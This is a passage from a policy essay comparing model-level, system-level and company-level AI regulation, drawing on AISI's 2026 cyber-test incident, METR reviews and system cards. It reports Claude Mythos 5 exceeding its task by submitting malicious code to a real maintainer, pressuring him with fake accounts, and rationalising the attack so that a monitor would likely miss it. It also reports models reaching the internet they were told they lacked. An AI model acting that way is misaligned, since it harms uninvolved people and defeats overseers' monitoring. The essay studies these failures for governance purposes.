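Model companies would still have responsibilities under this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to catch misuse by reviewing an account's past requests, possibly hundreds of them, than by having the model judge each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. When a model is available only through an API, the host is usually the company that trained it. That company would still be regulated, but the duty would apply to its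 service instead of the model's weights.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which risks should be addressed at which level. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their reasoning applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as bias and accidents, which they do not analyse in full.

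### A model that had the context

Deception by the model itself is a harder case for their argument, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows. In July 2026, AISI asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

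Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

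In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model had just lacked the facts, the case would resemble the phishing email. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the task with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

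After about four edits, Mythos 5 stated more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. (An operator would normally put such a rule in the system prompt, where it might carry more weight.)

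The second step of the phishing argument fails here because the model had the context and could state what followed from it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence points to "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

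Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions still hold, because safety depended on the setting even though the fault did not come from missing context. The same weights produced the right answer to a direct question but the wrong behaviour in a long task, so a test of direct questions would have been falsely reassuring. The attack reached a real person only because AISI had left internet access on, and the final defence was a maintainer who read the code.

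AISI's count of nine runs in 43 applies to one configuration, Mythos 5 in AISI's scaffolding with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It is not a rate for Fable 5, whose classifiers might have stopped the hacking before it reached anyone. The tested configuration is somewhat closer to what Mythos 5's approved customers receive, though AISI has said its test conditions do not reflect commercial use.

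The replays reveal more about the weights, because the attacks continued when the researchers changed the information given to the model. A tendency that persists across many configurations is about the strongest evidence about the weights that behavioural tests can provide. However, the replays all used the same basic task, and the tendency might appear less often in other tasks.

### The case for the system

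*AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues for regulating the system, using the example of an app whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". An engineer made the app safe by limiting its outputs, so the worst it can do is give the wrong label, however intelligent the model inside is and whatever its tendencies.

AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson from its own incident, concluding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. The people who connect a model to tools know which tools those are, who could be hurt and how closely anyone is monitoring the model. They can also make changes quickly, whereas retraining a model takes time and may not work.

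But the hot dog app is safe because it can do almost nothing. A customer who wants an agent to write software or answer patients' questions needs outputs that no engineer can list in advance, and each new permission gives a badly behaved model more ways to cause harm. The firm that grants the permissions usually can't inspect the model's weights, and it can't repair them.

The same fault turns up in many products. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scenario with seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers suspect that Opus 5.5 did better partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, customers may not see the same improvement.

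The study used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks are. The companion-app firm with eight employees could not do that after every update, and it would be wasteful for a thousand firms to try. A model developer or a public institute could do it once and share the results, though each firm would still have to test its own prompt and tools.

Duties based on use can also spread very widely. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted as a user, but the concern still applies to larger employers.

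A defender of system-level duties can answer that a firm can limit the damage from a model without repairing it. The firm can withhold permissions, require a person to approve anything irreversible, and refuse to buy a model without test results. Refusing to buy works only if the supplier has to provide the results or the customer is large enough to insist. Few of the laws on deployed products give customers a right to test results.

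### The case for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law should apply to developers based on characteristics of the developer, regardless of which models it has. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, a figure they offer only as an illustration. They would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role in regulating the most advanced AI.

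One reason is that a model's properties are an unstable trigger for regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly below the usual training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Models of this kind do better when given more time to work on an answer, which training compute does not measure. It is also unclear what counts toward the total, such as failed experiments or learning that continues after a model's release.

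Legislators could base the trigger on dangerous behaviour instead of a count of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such behaviour. This is a serious problem for alignment duties, because most of what regulators know about models' propensities comes from developers who looked for them.

Other risks do not come from any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's security, or a rival state might steal an unpublished training method. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. The Hugging Face intrusion did not come from a model alone either, since the weaknesses included OpenAI's test environment and its response to alerts as well as the models.

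Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. A failure in a bank's internal processes, however, can make its products risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A developer that runs its models on its own servers, updates them and filters their outputs seems more like the bank. The comparison is weaker for a company that publishes its models' weights and cannot recall them.

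Regulating the company would also avoid most disputes over what counts as a new model. A rule could require a covered developer to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and to make a further disclosure before any especially risky decision. Such a rule would cover the Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold. It would also cover an unreleased prototype, regardless of whether the prototype counted as being on the market.

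California moved partly in this direction two months later with SB 53, which combines a model-based trigger with duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a hybrid as a possible intermediate step but warned that it would keep some of the drawbacks of a model-based trigger.

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" treats this as a minor concern, because courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. The paper concedes that it has no very good answer to dangerous models from companies below the threshold. The protein-design model ESM3 would probably also fall outside the regulation, since the paper's definition concerns models meant to perform a wide range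 of intellectual tasks.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, which a federal body would develop with industry and keep up to date. Such a definition could cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But the duties would apply only after someone had discovered those capabilities, which would bring back the incentive not to look for them.

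Another complaint is about what the law requires of the companies it covers. ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is a fair criticism of laws that let companies write their own frameworks, but it is not an argument against a company-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what covered companies should have to do, and mention options ranging from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

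An intermediate proposal, published by Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation. The proposal relies on the organisation's governance design and a supervising agency to prevent this.

### METR's review and the limits of company evidence

A company-based law depends on someone being able to judge the company from several kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low by combining claims about its models' hidden capabilities and alignment with descriptions of how it monitors agents, isolates them and protects the weights.

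In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and did not think the company's report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

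Their conclusion describes an organisation, because it concerns the risk from models that Anthropic trained, guarded and used in a particular way that summer. But it rests mainly on a claim about what the models could do. That claim is not evidence that the models were well aligned, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe poses little catastrophic risk whatever it tends to do. The finding is compatible with AISI's, because Mythos 5 could be willing to trick a software maintainer and still be unable to do damage on the scale METR was considering.

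A finding of this kind also holds only for a limited time, because the main reason for thinking the risk low would disappear if Anthropic trained a more capable model with the same propensities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review published in November, gives some idea of how soon that could happen. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

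Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Such rights still matter to a regulator who wants to rely on an audit, because a less favourable review might not have been published.

Outside reviewers can still find mistakes. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, partly on the basis of its own tests, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

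Giving an assessor more access does not necessarily give the public more to examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if readers have to rely on such trust. She notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned in training to do well on it.

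### From model cards to system cards

Developers have also changed the documents they publish about their models. Model cards began in 2019 as short summaries of what a trained model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4 that covered monitoring and usage policies as well as changes to the model. Anthropic still used "model card" for Claude 3 a year later, but had switched to "system card" by the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

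"System card" is a more accurate name than "model card" when the document covers a product that the developer runs itself, since much of what makes the product acceptable to release lies outside the weights. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a "model card" again because other people would build the systems around the models.

A system card still covers only the configurations its developer chose to test. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used the system card alongside its own measurements, outside research and unpublished material from the company.

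### Matching evidence to claims

Logs can reveal behaviour that no test was designed to find. Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests in which they had been told they had no access. Anthropic then searched its stored transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, finding the four known incidents but no others as serious. But such a review can only find behaviour that the reviewer recognises as bad. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning contained an excuse for it.

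In the table below, a weight-level test is one where the tester can examine or alter the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning a copy. The other three kinds of evidence don't require access to the weights.

| Evidence | What it describes | What it can support | What it cannot settle | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-level tests | The model | Whether an ability is present, how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, and whether a tendency persists when the tester changes the model's surroundings | How often a finished product will misbehave | The developer, evaluators it admits, or anyone if the weights are open |
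| Scaffolded evaluations | One configuration | How often the system lies, exceeds its instructions or causes harm under stated conditions | Behaviour with other prompts, tools or safeguards, or when the model does not suspect a test | The developer, the firm that builds the product, or an outside body with access, such as AISI |
| Deployment logs | A system in use | What happened, how often, and whether an update changed it | What the system would do with new permissions, or harm that the logs or their reviewers missed | Whoever runs each part: the model company for API requests, the product firm for conversations, the deployer for outcomes |
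| Company audits | An organisation | Whether staff follow procedures, who can stop a test, and whether the company's case for low risk holds up at a given date | Whether a particular model is honest or obedient | Auditors with the company's consent, or regulators with powers to inspect |
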